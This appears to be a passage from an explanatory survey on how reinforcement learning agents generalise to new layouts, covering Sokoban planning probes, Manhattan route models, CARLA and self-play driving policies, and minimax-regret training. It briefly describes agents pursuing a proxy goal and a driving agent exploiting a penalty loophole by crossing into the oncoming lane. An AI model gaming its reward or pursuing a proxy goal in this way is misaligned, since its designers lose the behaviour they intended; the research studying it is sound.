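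In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an agent plans ahead. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given the board directly, which suggests that the network itself had computed these future moves.

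When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the network began with a short route that would not work and replaced it with a longer one. The researchers could also edit the network's activity to make the agent form and follow a different plan. This suggests that the agent uses the plans, since a network can contain information that doesn't affect its behaviour.

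In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used a probe for box movements that predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. Using this probe to edit the network changed the agent's action as intended 49% of the time. A probe for the agent's own movements also made fairly good predictions, but edits based on it worked only 7% of the time.

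The same researchers tested the agent on larger levels. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards with four boxes, and its final layer could not accept boards of any other size. They replaced that layer with a simpler one that worked on boards of any size, without retraining the rest of the network. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels larger in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 levels within the original size.

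Larger levels can also be harder and have more boxes, so the difference does not isolate the effect of size. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also built simple zig-zag levels of any length they chose. The agent solved these up to 15 × 15 but failed from 16 × 16 onwards, however much extra computation they allowed it before its first move.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain why. In this network, certain channels each represent a direction. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. The network builds a route as follows:

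1. It marks the first few squares of a route next to each box and each target.
2. Small filters extend these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until they meet.
3. If a piece runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it, which lets another route develop.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with higher values suppresses the other.

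On large boards, the values faded as a route got longer. For example, if the value fell by 10% with each square, 35% would remain after 10 squares but only 4% after 30. The training levels were small, so the filters had never had to maintain the values along long routes.

The researchers then multiplied the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2. Without any further training, the agent solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25. It also solved a 40 × 40 version of another level that had previously defeated it at 30 × 30. A larger increase could make the plan chaotic. (The paper's main text gives the successful factor as 1.4, but the appendix that describes the experiment gives 1.2 and shows a failure at 1.4.)

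The agent had learned a fairly general way to find routes, which failed over long distances, although the scores alone might have suggested that it had memorised solutions to small puzzles. The repair is strong evidence for the route-finding explanation, but the researchers demonstrated the repair on only two level designs. They found the same basic planning structure in four more networks trained with different random seeds.

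Two 2026 papers found that other Sokoban agents also build their plans gradually. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, a four-layer network started with more complete plans than a two-layer one, but the smaller network caught up over the next few moves. In *Looped Actor*, a network passed its activity through the same layers repeatedly, and the best plan became easier to decode with more passes. More computation can therefore improve a plan on ordinary puzzles, but the zig-zag levels show that it is not always enough on larger ones.

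### Recovering a street map from a model's directions

Researchers can also study what a model has learned about a layout from its outputs alone. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with routes through Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They studied a sequence model, trained without reward to predict the next turn in a written list of directions, much as a language model predicts the next word. Although it was not a reinforcement learning agent, the same question applies of whether it learned a layout or only habits that work on familiar routes.

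The researchers used a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. They trained one model on the shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets. On new pairs of start and end points, the first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

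Such accuracy can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that picks columns at random, whatever the state of the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Likewise, a model can output a legal turn at most intersections without tracking its location.

The researchers drew the map implied by a model's directions by collecting its routes between 6,400 pairs of places and tracing them turn by turn on the real intersections. They added a false street only when real streets could not account for a route. The map from the random-walk model contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. The researchers also drew a map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the same rate as the model's errors, and it looked much more like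 Manhattan.

They then forced the models to take detours by sometimes replacing the chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows the percentage of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

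The streets stayed the same throughout, so the test covered only unfamiliar routes within a familiar city. As with policy confounding, a model trained only on efficient routes can fail as soon as something forces it off them.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the models had learned a coherent map, but Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the random-walk model had. They calculated the typical pattern of internal activity for each intersection and used these patterns to identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. A separate probe correctly predicted which intersection a turn would lead to for 89.2% of legal turns at intersections left out of its training.

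The model also used this map. When the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's current intersection with the pattern for another, the model usually chose the turn that would have been right from that other intersection.

The model failed because it sometimes misrepresented the taxi's position. Its patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The model may then take a turn that exists at that intersection but not at the taxi's real position. This happened particularly when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test used to draw the map.

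When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The success rate in a demanding detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, so losing track of its position explains some of the agent's failures on that test, but perhaps not all.

The original conclusion is better supported for the model trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections from its activity, and it completed none of the routes in their detour test. The model trained on wandering routes evidently learned much more about how the streets connect.

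A map drawn from a model's outputs therefore can't show whether the model has a bad map or has a good one but gets lost. The earlier comparison with random errors did not settle this, probably because a model that has lost its place makes mistakes in a different pattern from random errors. Neither study changed the streets, so neither shows how well such a model would navigate a new layout.

### What an environment gives away

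An audit of the environment looks for regularities that an agent could exploit. Song and colleagues describe one source of them by splitting what the agent sees into two parts:

$$\phi_\theta(s)=h(f(s),g_\theta(s))$$

Here $s$ is the state of the game and $\theta$ identifies the level. The function $f$ produces features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the positions of the character and monsters. The function $g_\theta$ produces features that depend on the level, such as the background, and $h$ combines the two into an image. If the background scrolls as the character moves, both sets of features reveal the character's position. With only one training level, an agent can use either set, or any mixture of the two, and choose the same actions.

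Song and colleagues studied this in a simple control problem where $f$ produced 100 numbers and $g_\theta$ produced 1,000. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. For a one-step version, they proved that standard training cannot remove the reliance on $g_\theta$ that comes from the network's random starting weights. In the full problem, adding layers or widening them reduced the gap.

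The Sonic timer is a slightly different problem because it looks the same in every level. It stops being useful when the layout changes, because 30 seconds no longer corresponds to the same obstacle. Comparing the training and test images would not reveal this.

Starting positions can also narrow what an agent learns. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained simulated robots that normally began every episode in almost the same pose, then tested them from a wider range of poses without changing their bodies or the physics. The table gives average returns for a two-legged walker.

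| Range of starting poses in the test | Trained on the usual narrow range | Trained on the same range as the test |
|---|---|---|
| Usual narrow range | 2,459 | 2,459 |
| 30% of each joint's range | 644 | 2,359 |
| Full range | 10 | 585 |

At 30%, the wider range made the task only slightly harder for a walker that had trained on it, so most of the loss came from training on a narrow range. At the full range, the task was much harder for both walkers. The result depends on the robot. A simulated cheetah trained on the narrow range scored 2,118 on the full range, slightly more than the 2,002 scored by one trained on the full range. Reda and colleagues think the cheetah is naturally stable and quickly settles into similar positions wherever it starts.

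The way an episode ends also affects learning. If a walking robot's episode ends as soon as it falls, the robot gets no practice at standing up. If a maze ends after 50 steps, an agent gets little experience of recovering from a long detour. A short limit can also lead agents to learn the wrong goal, as when agents trained on 25-step episodes learned to keep collecting shields. In the taxi data, training rides began only 9 moves from the destination, whereas the places in the map test were typically 32 moves apart.

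### Auditing a maze step by step

An audit of the maze whose exit is always on the right could go as follows.

1. **List everything the agent observes.** This includes timers, scores, backgrounds and any numbers supplied alongside the image. Train an agent on each suspicious item alone, as Song and colleagues did with the scoreboard. If it does well, it can solve the training levels without seeing the maze.
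2. **Measure the layouts.** Generate several thousand training mazes and record the exit's position, the first correct turn, the length of the route and the number of dead ends. Look for features that never vary or always vary together. The exit's position would stand out immediately.
3. **Try simple rules.** Write programs that keep right, follow a wall or repeat a fixed list of moves. If "keep right" solves 96% of the training mazes and the trained agent solves 97%, the agent had little reason to learn anything else.
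4. **Check how episodes start and end.** Record the starting positions, the time limit and the events that end an episode. Then list situations that could occur in use but never occur in training, such as starting in a dead end.
5. **Record where the trained agent goes.** Compare its routes early and late in training. If it has settled on a single route, policy confounding is a risk.
6. **Break one regularity at a time.** Move the exit but leave everything else alone, and write down in advance where each possible rule would take the agent. Train another agent on the altered mazes to check that they are not simply harder.
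7. **Fix the maze generator and repeat.** Once the exit can be anywhere, another regularity may become the easiest one to exploit.

The same steps apply to a simulated road network, where the features to measure would include junction types, route lengths and the places where other vehicles appear.

An audit shows which shortcuts are available but not which ones the agent has learned. It also depends on the auditors choosing the right things to measure. Someone who tabulated only the layouts of the Sonic levels would have missed the timer, which the saliency map highlighted.

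## Driving policies on unfamiliar roads

An agent can come to rely on regularities in road networks, as the maze agent relies on the exit being on the right. Traffic keeps to one side, lanes have similar widths, and a city may have only a few kinds of junction. Designers add further assumptions when they choose what the agent observes and what earns reward. A policy that drives well in a new town may have learned a general skill, or its inputs may have left out most of what was new about the town.

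### How assumptions about roads reach the agent

Many driving agents observe their position relative to the lane instead of their position in the city. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that receive their distance from the centre of the lane, their angle to it and the curve of the road. A car half a metre too far left then gives the policy much the same input in Boston as in Singapore, and the same small turn of the wheel corrects its position. This helps a policy transfer wherever someone has mapped the lanes, but it is little use in a car park or on an access road that the map leaves out.

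The agent may also receive a route from a planner, an ordinary program that searches the map for a path. The planner handles the part of the task that depends most on the layout, and gives the agent turn commands or a string of points to follow. If the route is a string of points, a right turn in an unfamiliar town becomes a line that bends right, like many lines the agent followed in training.

The reward can depend on a correct path that the agent's inputs do not show. For example, a designer may subtract reward whenever the car strays from a reference path. Between junctions, this trains the car to stay in its lane. At a junction, it also favours one exit over the others, and the agent can learn which one only if something it observes indicates the correct exit.

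Other assumptions come from the training roads. If traffic keeps to the right on every training map, the rules "keep right" and "use the lane that runs in your direction" earn the same reward. An agent that has only encountered junctions with traffic lights has never practised giving way at junctions without them.

### Two training towns and no directions

CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, has numbered towns with different road networks. Khanzada and Kwon (2026), in *Dreaming Across Towns*, trained agents in Town05 and Town06 and tested them in Town03 and Town04, using six fixed routes in each town. To focus on road layout, they kept the weather clear and removed all other traffic. The agent received images from one front camera and succeeded if it got within 2 metres of the goal.

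All the agents were versions of DreamerV3, a method in which an agent learns to predict its future observations and rewards, then practises on its own predictions. Khanzada and Kwon's new version added two tasks during training. The agent had to predict the numerical summary that OpenCLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures, would give of upcoming camera images. It also had to learn internal features from which a classifier would struggle to tell which training town the car was in. Together, the tasks were meant to keep information about the scene and discard whatever was peculiar to one town.

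The table gives average success over five training runs, with 60 test episodes per run in each town.

| Version of the agent | Town03 | Town04 |
|---|---|---|
| Both extra tasks | 36.6% | 85.6% |
| Random changes to image brightness, sharpness and noise | 29.5% | 80.0% |
| Hiding the town, applied to the standard features | 28.3% | 82.5% |
| Extra network layers with the prediction task only | 12.5% | 53.4% |
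| Extra network layers with no extra task | 10.5% | 54.7% |
| Extra network layers with hiding the town only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard agent | 5.3% | 33.4% |

The agent with both tasks did best in both towns. Khanzada and Kwon compared runs with the same random seed and found that this agent led the agent with altered images by 7.1 percentage points in Town03 (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 11.6). Its smallest lead was 3.1 points, over the simpler town-hiding agent in Town04.

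Altering the images made a much bigger difference, raising success from 5.3% to 29.5% in Town03 and from 33.4% to 80.0% in Town04. Because this did not change the roads, much of the standard agent's failure probably came from the appearance of the new towns. Fixing the weather and removing traffic did not isolate the effect of layout, because the buildings and surroundings still differed.

The two extra tasks helped only when used together. The prediction task alone did about as well as the extra layers with no task. With only the town-hiding task, the car drove at about 1 km/h and never reached a goal. Khanzada and Kwon suggest that hiding the town destroys useful information unless the prediction task preserves it. The method is also sensitive to changes, since adding a further task based on town labels cut success to 8.2% in Town03 and 56.9% in Town04.

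It is less clear what the prediction task taught the agent. The task covered only the next five steps, or a quarter of a second, in which the car travelled about a metre at its average speed in Town03. That is too short to teach an agent to anticipate the next junction. Hiding which town the agent is in also has a limit, because a feature can be useless for telling Town05 from Town06 and still mislead the agent in Town03. Khanzada and Kwon acknowledge this and base their conclusions on the driving tests.

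### How much of the failure is missing information

Each episode had one correct route, but the agent received no directions. It lost 10 points per step when the car was a metre from the reference path. At 20 steps a second, an agent that stayed at that distance for one second lost 200 points, as much as the bonus for reaching the goal. In the training towns, an agent could use nearby buildings to learn which way each of the 12 routes turned. It had no such landmarks in a new town, and Khanzada and Kwon accept that several exits may look equally plausible.

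As in Biedenkapp's example of an unseen context, this limits what any policy could achieve. If each route has one junction with two equally likely exits, a policy without directions can complete at most half the routes on average. With two such junctions per route, the limit is a quarter. A success rate of 36.6% in Town03 might therefore be close to the best possible or far below it, depending on how many junctions are ambiguous.

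The results for individual routes fit this explanation. In Town03, the agents trained on altered images succeeded in 98% of episodes on one route, 74% on another and none on the other four. In Town04, they succeeded in at least 92% of episodes on five routes and none on the sixth. Agents that always went straight on at junctions could produce this pattern. So could agents that could not get round one particular bend, because attempts at the same route on an empty road tend to go the same way.

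The agent with both extra tasks had some success on every route in Town03, with success rates from 23% to 69%, but the altered-image agent did better on the route it nearly always completed. Giving both agents a turn command at each junction would show how many of their failures came from missing information. Counting the episodes in which the car drove competently down the wrong road would also help.

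### The same towns with a route to follow

*CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) gives its agent a detailed route. The agent observes 99 numbers, 26 of which describe where to go. These 26 include the positions of the next ten points on the route, the car's distance from the route and the position of the goal. The other numbers give the car's speed and controls, the state of the traffic lights, and the distances to obstacles measured by a laser scanner (LiDAR).

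The agent trained with PPO in Town05 only. Its routes grew from 10–20 metres to 100–150 metres over five stages, while the reward gradually put more weight on following the route and obeying traffic lights. Saleem and Kim then tested the finished policy on 100 random routes of 100–150 metres in each of eight towns. It reached the goal in 99% of episodes in Town05 and in 93% to 98% in Town01, Town03, Town06 and Town10. The success rate was lower in Town02 (83%), Town07 (78%) and Town04 (68%).

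Khanzada and Kwon's agents did much worse in Town03 than in Town04, but CORAL did better in Town03, succeeding in 94% of episodes there and 68% in Town04. Neither town is simply harder or less like the training roads. CORAL's high score in Town03 is consistent with agents without directions having taken wrong exits there. However, the studies used different routes and sensors, and Khanzada and Kwon ended an episode after one second off the road, while a CORAL test episode could continue.

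CORAL's agent barely needed to sense its surroundings in Town05, where it still succeeded in 98% of episodes after Saleem and Kim removed its laser scanner and retrained it. There was no traffic and the route ran along clear road, so following the route points was usually enough. The cross-town test therefore mainly shows that an agent can follow a supplied path in a new place. The scanner may have mattered more in Town04 and Town07, where 25% and 22% of episodes ended in a collision with a fixed object, but the researchers removed it only in Town05.

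Agents given a route could still fail, even in the training town. Two comparison agents received the same 26 route numbers but reached the goal in 5% and 10% of episodes on the longest routes in Town05. Their rewards depended on the car's position in whatever lane it occupied, which gave the agents less incentive to follow the route. These agents also used camera images and had no information about traffic lights, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. Each result comes from a single training run.

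Reaching the goal is also weak evidence that an agent obeys traffic rules. Across the eight towns, CORAL's agent ran 347 of the 986 red lights it met. It ran 40% of them in Town05 and 34% in the other towns. The agent had never properly learned to stop at red lights, so this was not a failure of transfer.

### From Boston to Singapore

Companies that expand driverless services commonly collect human driving data in each new city. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tried to replace those data with practice on a map. They used recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore, divided into nine-second scenes. The policy observes its vehicle's speed and goal, nearby vehicles, and pieces of road. A vehicle succeeds if it gets within 2 metres of its goal before the scene ends. In the main test, the policy controls all the moving vehicles.

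The starting policy was trained to imitate human drivers in 3,200 Boston scenes, without reinforcement learning. It succeeded in 56% of cases in Boston and 42% in Singapore. A policy trained on the same number of Singapore scenes succeeded in 55% of cases in Singapore. Training in Boston instead of Singapore therefore lowered the success rate in Singapore by about 13 percentage points, and most of the failures would probably have happened without a change of city.

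Wang and colleagues' method, called NOMAD, adapts this policy to the new city as follows.

1. A program takes pieces of the Singapore lane map and places vehicles and goals on them at random, using local speed limits and a typical density of traffic. It creates eight scenes per piece of map, or 25,600 in all.
2. Copies of the policy drive all the moving vehicles. Each vehicle earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
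3. The policy trains by PPO for a billion steps, with a penalty for drifting too far from the human drivers it first copied.

The full objective is

$$J(\theta)=J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi^0(\cdot|o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|o)\right)\right]$$

where $J_{\text{PPO}}$ favours actions that earn reward, $\pi^0$ is the imitation policy, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $o$ is an observation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two policies are, and $\lambda$ is 0.08. Suppose the imitation policy gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each. If the new policy changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is about 0.04. If it changes them to 0.99 and 0.01, the penalty is about 0.13. The policy can therefore abandon a human habit, but only if the reward justifies it.

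The table compares training methods. The realism score measures how closely the vehicles' movements match those of human drivers in the same scenes.

| Training | Success in Singapore | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation in Boston | 42% | 0.680 |
| Imitation in Singapore | 55% | 0.701 |
| Imitation in Boston, then self-play on the Singapore map | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Self-play on the Singapore map only | About 99% | 0.65–0.70 |
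| Replay of human driving, rounded to the policy's available actions | 88% | 0.806 |

The ranges for NOMAD cover versions saved at different points in training, some more successful and others more realistic. Its success rate can exceed that of the human replay because rounding makes some recorded cars miss their goals. Without rounding, the replay succeeds every time, so a higher rate does not mean that NOMAD drives better than people.

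Most of the improvement came from vehicles staying on the road. Off-road failures fell from 36.0% of cases to 0.9%, collisions from 3.9% to 0.7%, and timeouts from 20.5% to 6.5%. Success was somewhat lower when the other vehicles replayed recorded human driving, but the gains held, so the policy had not merely learned to cooperate with copies of itself.

The adapted policy was tested on roads it had already practised on, because all the Singapore recordings come from one district and the practice scenes used the same road network as the test scenes. The 42% is the zero-shot result, while the 87% to 94% measures how well the policy handled new traffic after practising on the target map. The researchers also estimated traffic density and speed limits from recorded Singapore traffic, so the method used slightly more than a map in this experiment, though it did not copy anyone's driving there.

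### Driving on the wrong side

In one example, Wang and colleagues moved an imitation policy without adaptation from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, to Boston, where it drives on the right. One vehicle kept left, entered the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end of the scene, three of the four vehicles the policy controlled had collided, two had left the road and none had reached its goal. After self-play on the Boston map, all four kept right and reached their goals.

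A test suggests that keeping to the wrong side of the road did not cause most of the failures in the new city. The researchers mirrored the Singapore map so that its traffic kept to the right, as in Boston, but the Boston policy's success rate rose only from 42.3% to 44.0%. Mirroring the Boston map raised the Singapore policy's success rate from 36.7% to 38.2%.

The side of the road people drive on therefore accounts for only a small part of the loss. Wang and colleagues attribute the rest to differences in junctions, road shapes, lane widths and traffic density. They did not vary these one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. They found that NOMAD brought similar gains between Boston and Pittsburgh, where people drive on the right in both cities.

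### More practice in the wrong city

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the policy needed the Singapore map or just more training. They trained the imitation policy further in Boston using self-play reinforcement learning, with the same reward and training procedure, and then tested it in Singapore. It did better than the imitation policy alone, but its success levelled off far below NOMAD's and its driving became only slightly more realistic.

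This control is more informative about reinforcement learning than the 42% result, which came from a policy trained only to imitate people. It shows that an agent can practise extensively in one city and improve much less in another. The researchers conclude that what agents learn through self-play is largely specific to the city.

However, the two kinds of practice differed in more than the map. In Boston the agents started from recorded scenes, whereas NOMAD used randomly generated ones, with eight arrangements of traffic for each piece of road. The generated scenes also had more moving vehicles, spaced further apart. Some of NOMAD's advantage could have come from this extra variety. Self-play on randomly generated scenes in Boston, followed by the same test in Singapore, would separate the effect of the map from that of the scenes.

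### Self-play on altered maps

Self-play could still produce a policy that drives well in unfamiliar places, despite the poor transfer from Boston. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a policy by self-play alone, without human driving data, in a simulator called Gigaflow. The agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres, equivalent to about 9,500 years of driving. This took over a trillion steps across all vehicles, roughly a thousand times as many as NOMAD used.

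The Gigaflow simulator has eight synthetic maps with 136 km of lanes in total. It randomly stretches, skews, flips and reflects them, so a junction can appear with many angles and sizes. Reflecting a map can also switch the side of the road on which traffic drives. Changing the maps in this way is a form of domain randomisation, which means training on environments drawn at random from a wide distribution.

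The other road users vary as well. Up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians share a map, and one network controls all of them. For each agent, the network receives the agent's size and numbers that set how much weight to give collisions, red lights and comfort. Some agents therefore drive cautiously, while others run red lights or occasionally drive against traffic. Because no agent can see another's settings, each must cope with a wide range of behaviour.

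Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy, without further training, on three benchmarks. CARLA supplied routes of 1–3 km, while nuPlan and Waymax used real maps and scenes based on recorded traffic. The policy beat the best previous systems on all three, although those systems were trained or designed for the particular benchmark. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers reviewed every one of these collisions and judged only five in Waymax and none in nuPlan to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

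The benchmarks differ in how well they test driving on unfamiliar roads. The CARLA benchmark has long drives, but Gigaflow's training maps also came from CARLA, so the policy may already have trained on versions of those roads. The real maps in nuPlan and Waymax were new to the policy, but those scenes last only 8 to 14 seconds and cover less than 100 metres.

Gigaflow's agents averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents in the researchers' own simulator, where the same policy controlled every vehicle and all were set to drive safely. This shows that the agents were reliable among copies of themselves, but it does not test transfer to a new city.

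The policy also had a lot of help with navigation. It received its destination and intermediate points, the shape of nearby lanes, and directions like those from a satellite navigation system, and it did not have to recognise roads in camera images. It still had to judge speeds, merge and give way to other vehicles, and it did this well on maps it had never seen.

### A policy trained on the map of one city

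Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in a similar way but used a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run the policies on a real car. The map has 436 km of lanes, more than three times as much as Gigaflow's eight maps. Each episode takes place in a random area 200 metres square, where the policy controls up to 32 agents.

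They trained two networks of about 600,000 parameters each, roughly a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. One, a Transformer, which can relate each observed object to every other, gathered 57 years of driving experience. The other, a simpler design called Deep Sets with an added memory, gathered 630 years in a similar amount of computing time.

Both Tartu policies did much worse than Gigaflow in CARLA. The benchmark's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction. On three sets of routes, they scored between 17 and 30, while Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99.

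Much of this gap came from differences in rules. On one set of routes, the Transformer completed 84% of the distance, compared with 97% for Gigaflow, but its average infraction factor was 0.41 against Gigaflow's 0.95. With the same distance and Gigaflow's infraction factor, the Transformer would have scored roughly 80 (84 × 0.95) instead of 29. This estimate is approximate because the benchmark calculates the score route by route.

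Stop signs were one cause. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common there, so the researchers did not penalise agents for crossing either kind of line. The policy learned a rule that suits Tartu and applied it in CARLA, where the law is different. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62% of them, the car had no one to give way to. In another 24%, the car stopped for other traffic but in the wrong place. The remaining 14% were dangerous.

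CARLA and the training simulator also had different rules for red lights. The researchers reviewed 110 violations by the Transformer policy and estimated that about 84% occurred because CARLA requires a car to be fully inside the junction before the light turns red, whereas in training it only had to be past the stop line. In the other 16%, the car used the oncoming lane to drive round the line. The training simulator penalised agents only for crossing the line itself, so the agent could have used this shortcut to avoid the penalty on the training map too.

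Other failures probably were related to road layout. The policies left the route in 45% of scenarios and got stuck in 17%. They sometimes stopped halfway round a tight turn even when there was room to finish it, and the researchers think this was because such turns were unlike those in training. But stopped vehicles were often blocking the way when the policies left the route, so even a wrong turn was not necessarily a failure to handle the junction's layout.

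The Transformer policy's collision record was broadly similar to Gigaflow's. Across the three sets of routes, it had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian. In some of these, another driver was at fault or the cars were already touching at the start. Despite the policy's low score, its learned ability to avoid other road users evidently transferred to CARLA.

Physical differences between environments can hide such skills completely. In early experiments, the Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. The researchers solved this by randomly varying how strongly each training car responded to its controls, without telling the agent. Someone who had tested only the early version might have wrongly concluded that the policies failed because of CARLA's road layouts.

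### Separating map variety from scale

It is tempting to conclude that Gigaflow transferred better because it had more varied maps. The two projects also differed in several other ways.

| | Gigaflow | Tartu policies |
|---|---|---|
| Training maps | Eight synthetic maps, randomly altered | One real city map |
| Length of lanes | 136 km | 436 km |
| Driving experience | About 9,500 years | 57 and 630 years |
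| Network size | About 6 million parameters | About 0.6 million parameters |
| CARLA maps in training | Yes | No |
| Driving score in CARLA | 92–99 | 17–30 |

The weaker policies had more road to train on, so the length of the lanes cannot explain the result, but any of the other differences might. The Deep Sets policy had 11 times as much experience as the Transformer and got similar scores overall, but their networks differed, so comparing these two Tartu policies does not show what role experience played. In preliminary tests, Sisask and colleagues found that larger networks made little difference, though they did not train one at Gigaflow's scale.

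Scale mattered in Gigaflow, where some skills, such as merging from three directions, became reliable only after 90 million to 1.6 billion kilometres of driving. But the training used all eight altered maps throughout, so this does not show how far a policy could get with the same amount of driving on one map. The Boston experiment has the opposite limitation, since it used recorded scenes from one city and far less practice. To separate the effects of variety and scale, researchers would have to train the same network for the same number of steps on one map, on eight maps, and on altered versions of each.

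Li, Peng and colleagues varied the number of training maps in *MetaDrive*, an earlier simulator that assembles roads from blocks such as bends, ramps and roundabouts, and tested the agents on new maps. Agents trained on few maps overfitted, and success on new maps rose with the number of training maps, much as it did with more levels in CoinRun. But new maps built from the same blocks are in-distribution, so the results do not show whether the agents could handle a kind of junction that none of their training maps contained.

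## Training methods meant to carry over to new layouts

As the coin and cheese experiments showed, adding variety to the training levels breaks a bad habit only if the habit reduces the agent's reward on some of them. Researchers have therefore worked on how to choose the levels an agent trains on and how often it sees each kind.

### Random levels and chosen levels

Domain randomisation is the standard approach. Before each round of training, a program draws a batch of levels from a fixed distribution. The agent plays them and updates its policy. Over many rounds, this favours the policy with the highest average return, and rare levels have little influence on that average.

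Unsupervised environment design replaces the fixed distribution with an algorithm, often called the teacher, that changes the levels in response to the agent's results. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats domain randomisation as the special case in which the teacher assigns all levels the same value and so picks among them at random.

Most teachers choose training levels where the agent has high regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's return. If the best policy would earn 0.95 in a maze and the agent earns 0.15, the regret is 0.80. The regret is 0 in a maze the agent has mastered, and also in a maze whose exit is walled off, because both the best policy and the agent earn 0 there. A teacher that chose levels only for their low returns would fill training with these sealed mazes.

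The best possible return is usually unknown, so the teacher has to estimate regret. PAIRED trains a second agent and uses the amount by which it outscores the first as the estimate. It also trains a generator, rewarding it for building levels where this difference is large. Prioritised level replay (PLR) stores useful levels as it comes across them instead of training a generator. ACCEL extends PLR by editing the stored levels.

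1. Draw some random levels and let the agent play them.
2. Estimate the agent's regret on each level and keep the highest-scoring ones in a buffer, which typically holds about 4,000.
3. Train the agent on levels from the buffer, favouring those with high scores and those it has not played recently, and update their scores.
4. Make small random changes to these levels, such as adding a wall, and keep the edited versions that score highly.
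5. Repeat. As the agent improves on a level, its score falls and other levels take its place.

PLR is the same method without the fourth step. In its "robust" version, the agent learns only from stored levels, not from the random ones used to look for candidates.

If the agent and the teacher both played perfectly, the result would be a minimax regret policy:

$$\pi_{\text{MMR}}\in\arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\,\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)$$

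Here $\theta$ is a level. The policy minimises its maximum regret across levels, whereas domain randomisation aims for good average performance.

### Levels that separate a goal from its proxy

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* whether this difference affects which goal an agent learns. In their main example, a version of the cheese maze, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner.

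They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is an example, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. A level separates the goals by $C$ if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best return for the true goal. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that takes a route that misses it and then stays in the corner earns nothing. The definition requires only one such policy because another route to the corner might pass the cheese.

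Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept any policy within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best.

The first theorem concerns training for the highest average return. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return there. This policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$.

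Suppose 1% of training mazes separate the goals and an average shortfall of up to 0.02 is acceptable in training. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 on average, which is within the limit. If 90% of the mazes in deployment separate the goals, and the policy loses nearly the whole reward in each of them ($C$ close to 1), it loses about 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 of a possible 1 on average.

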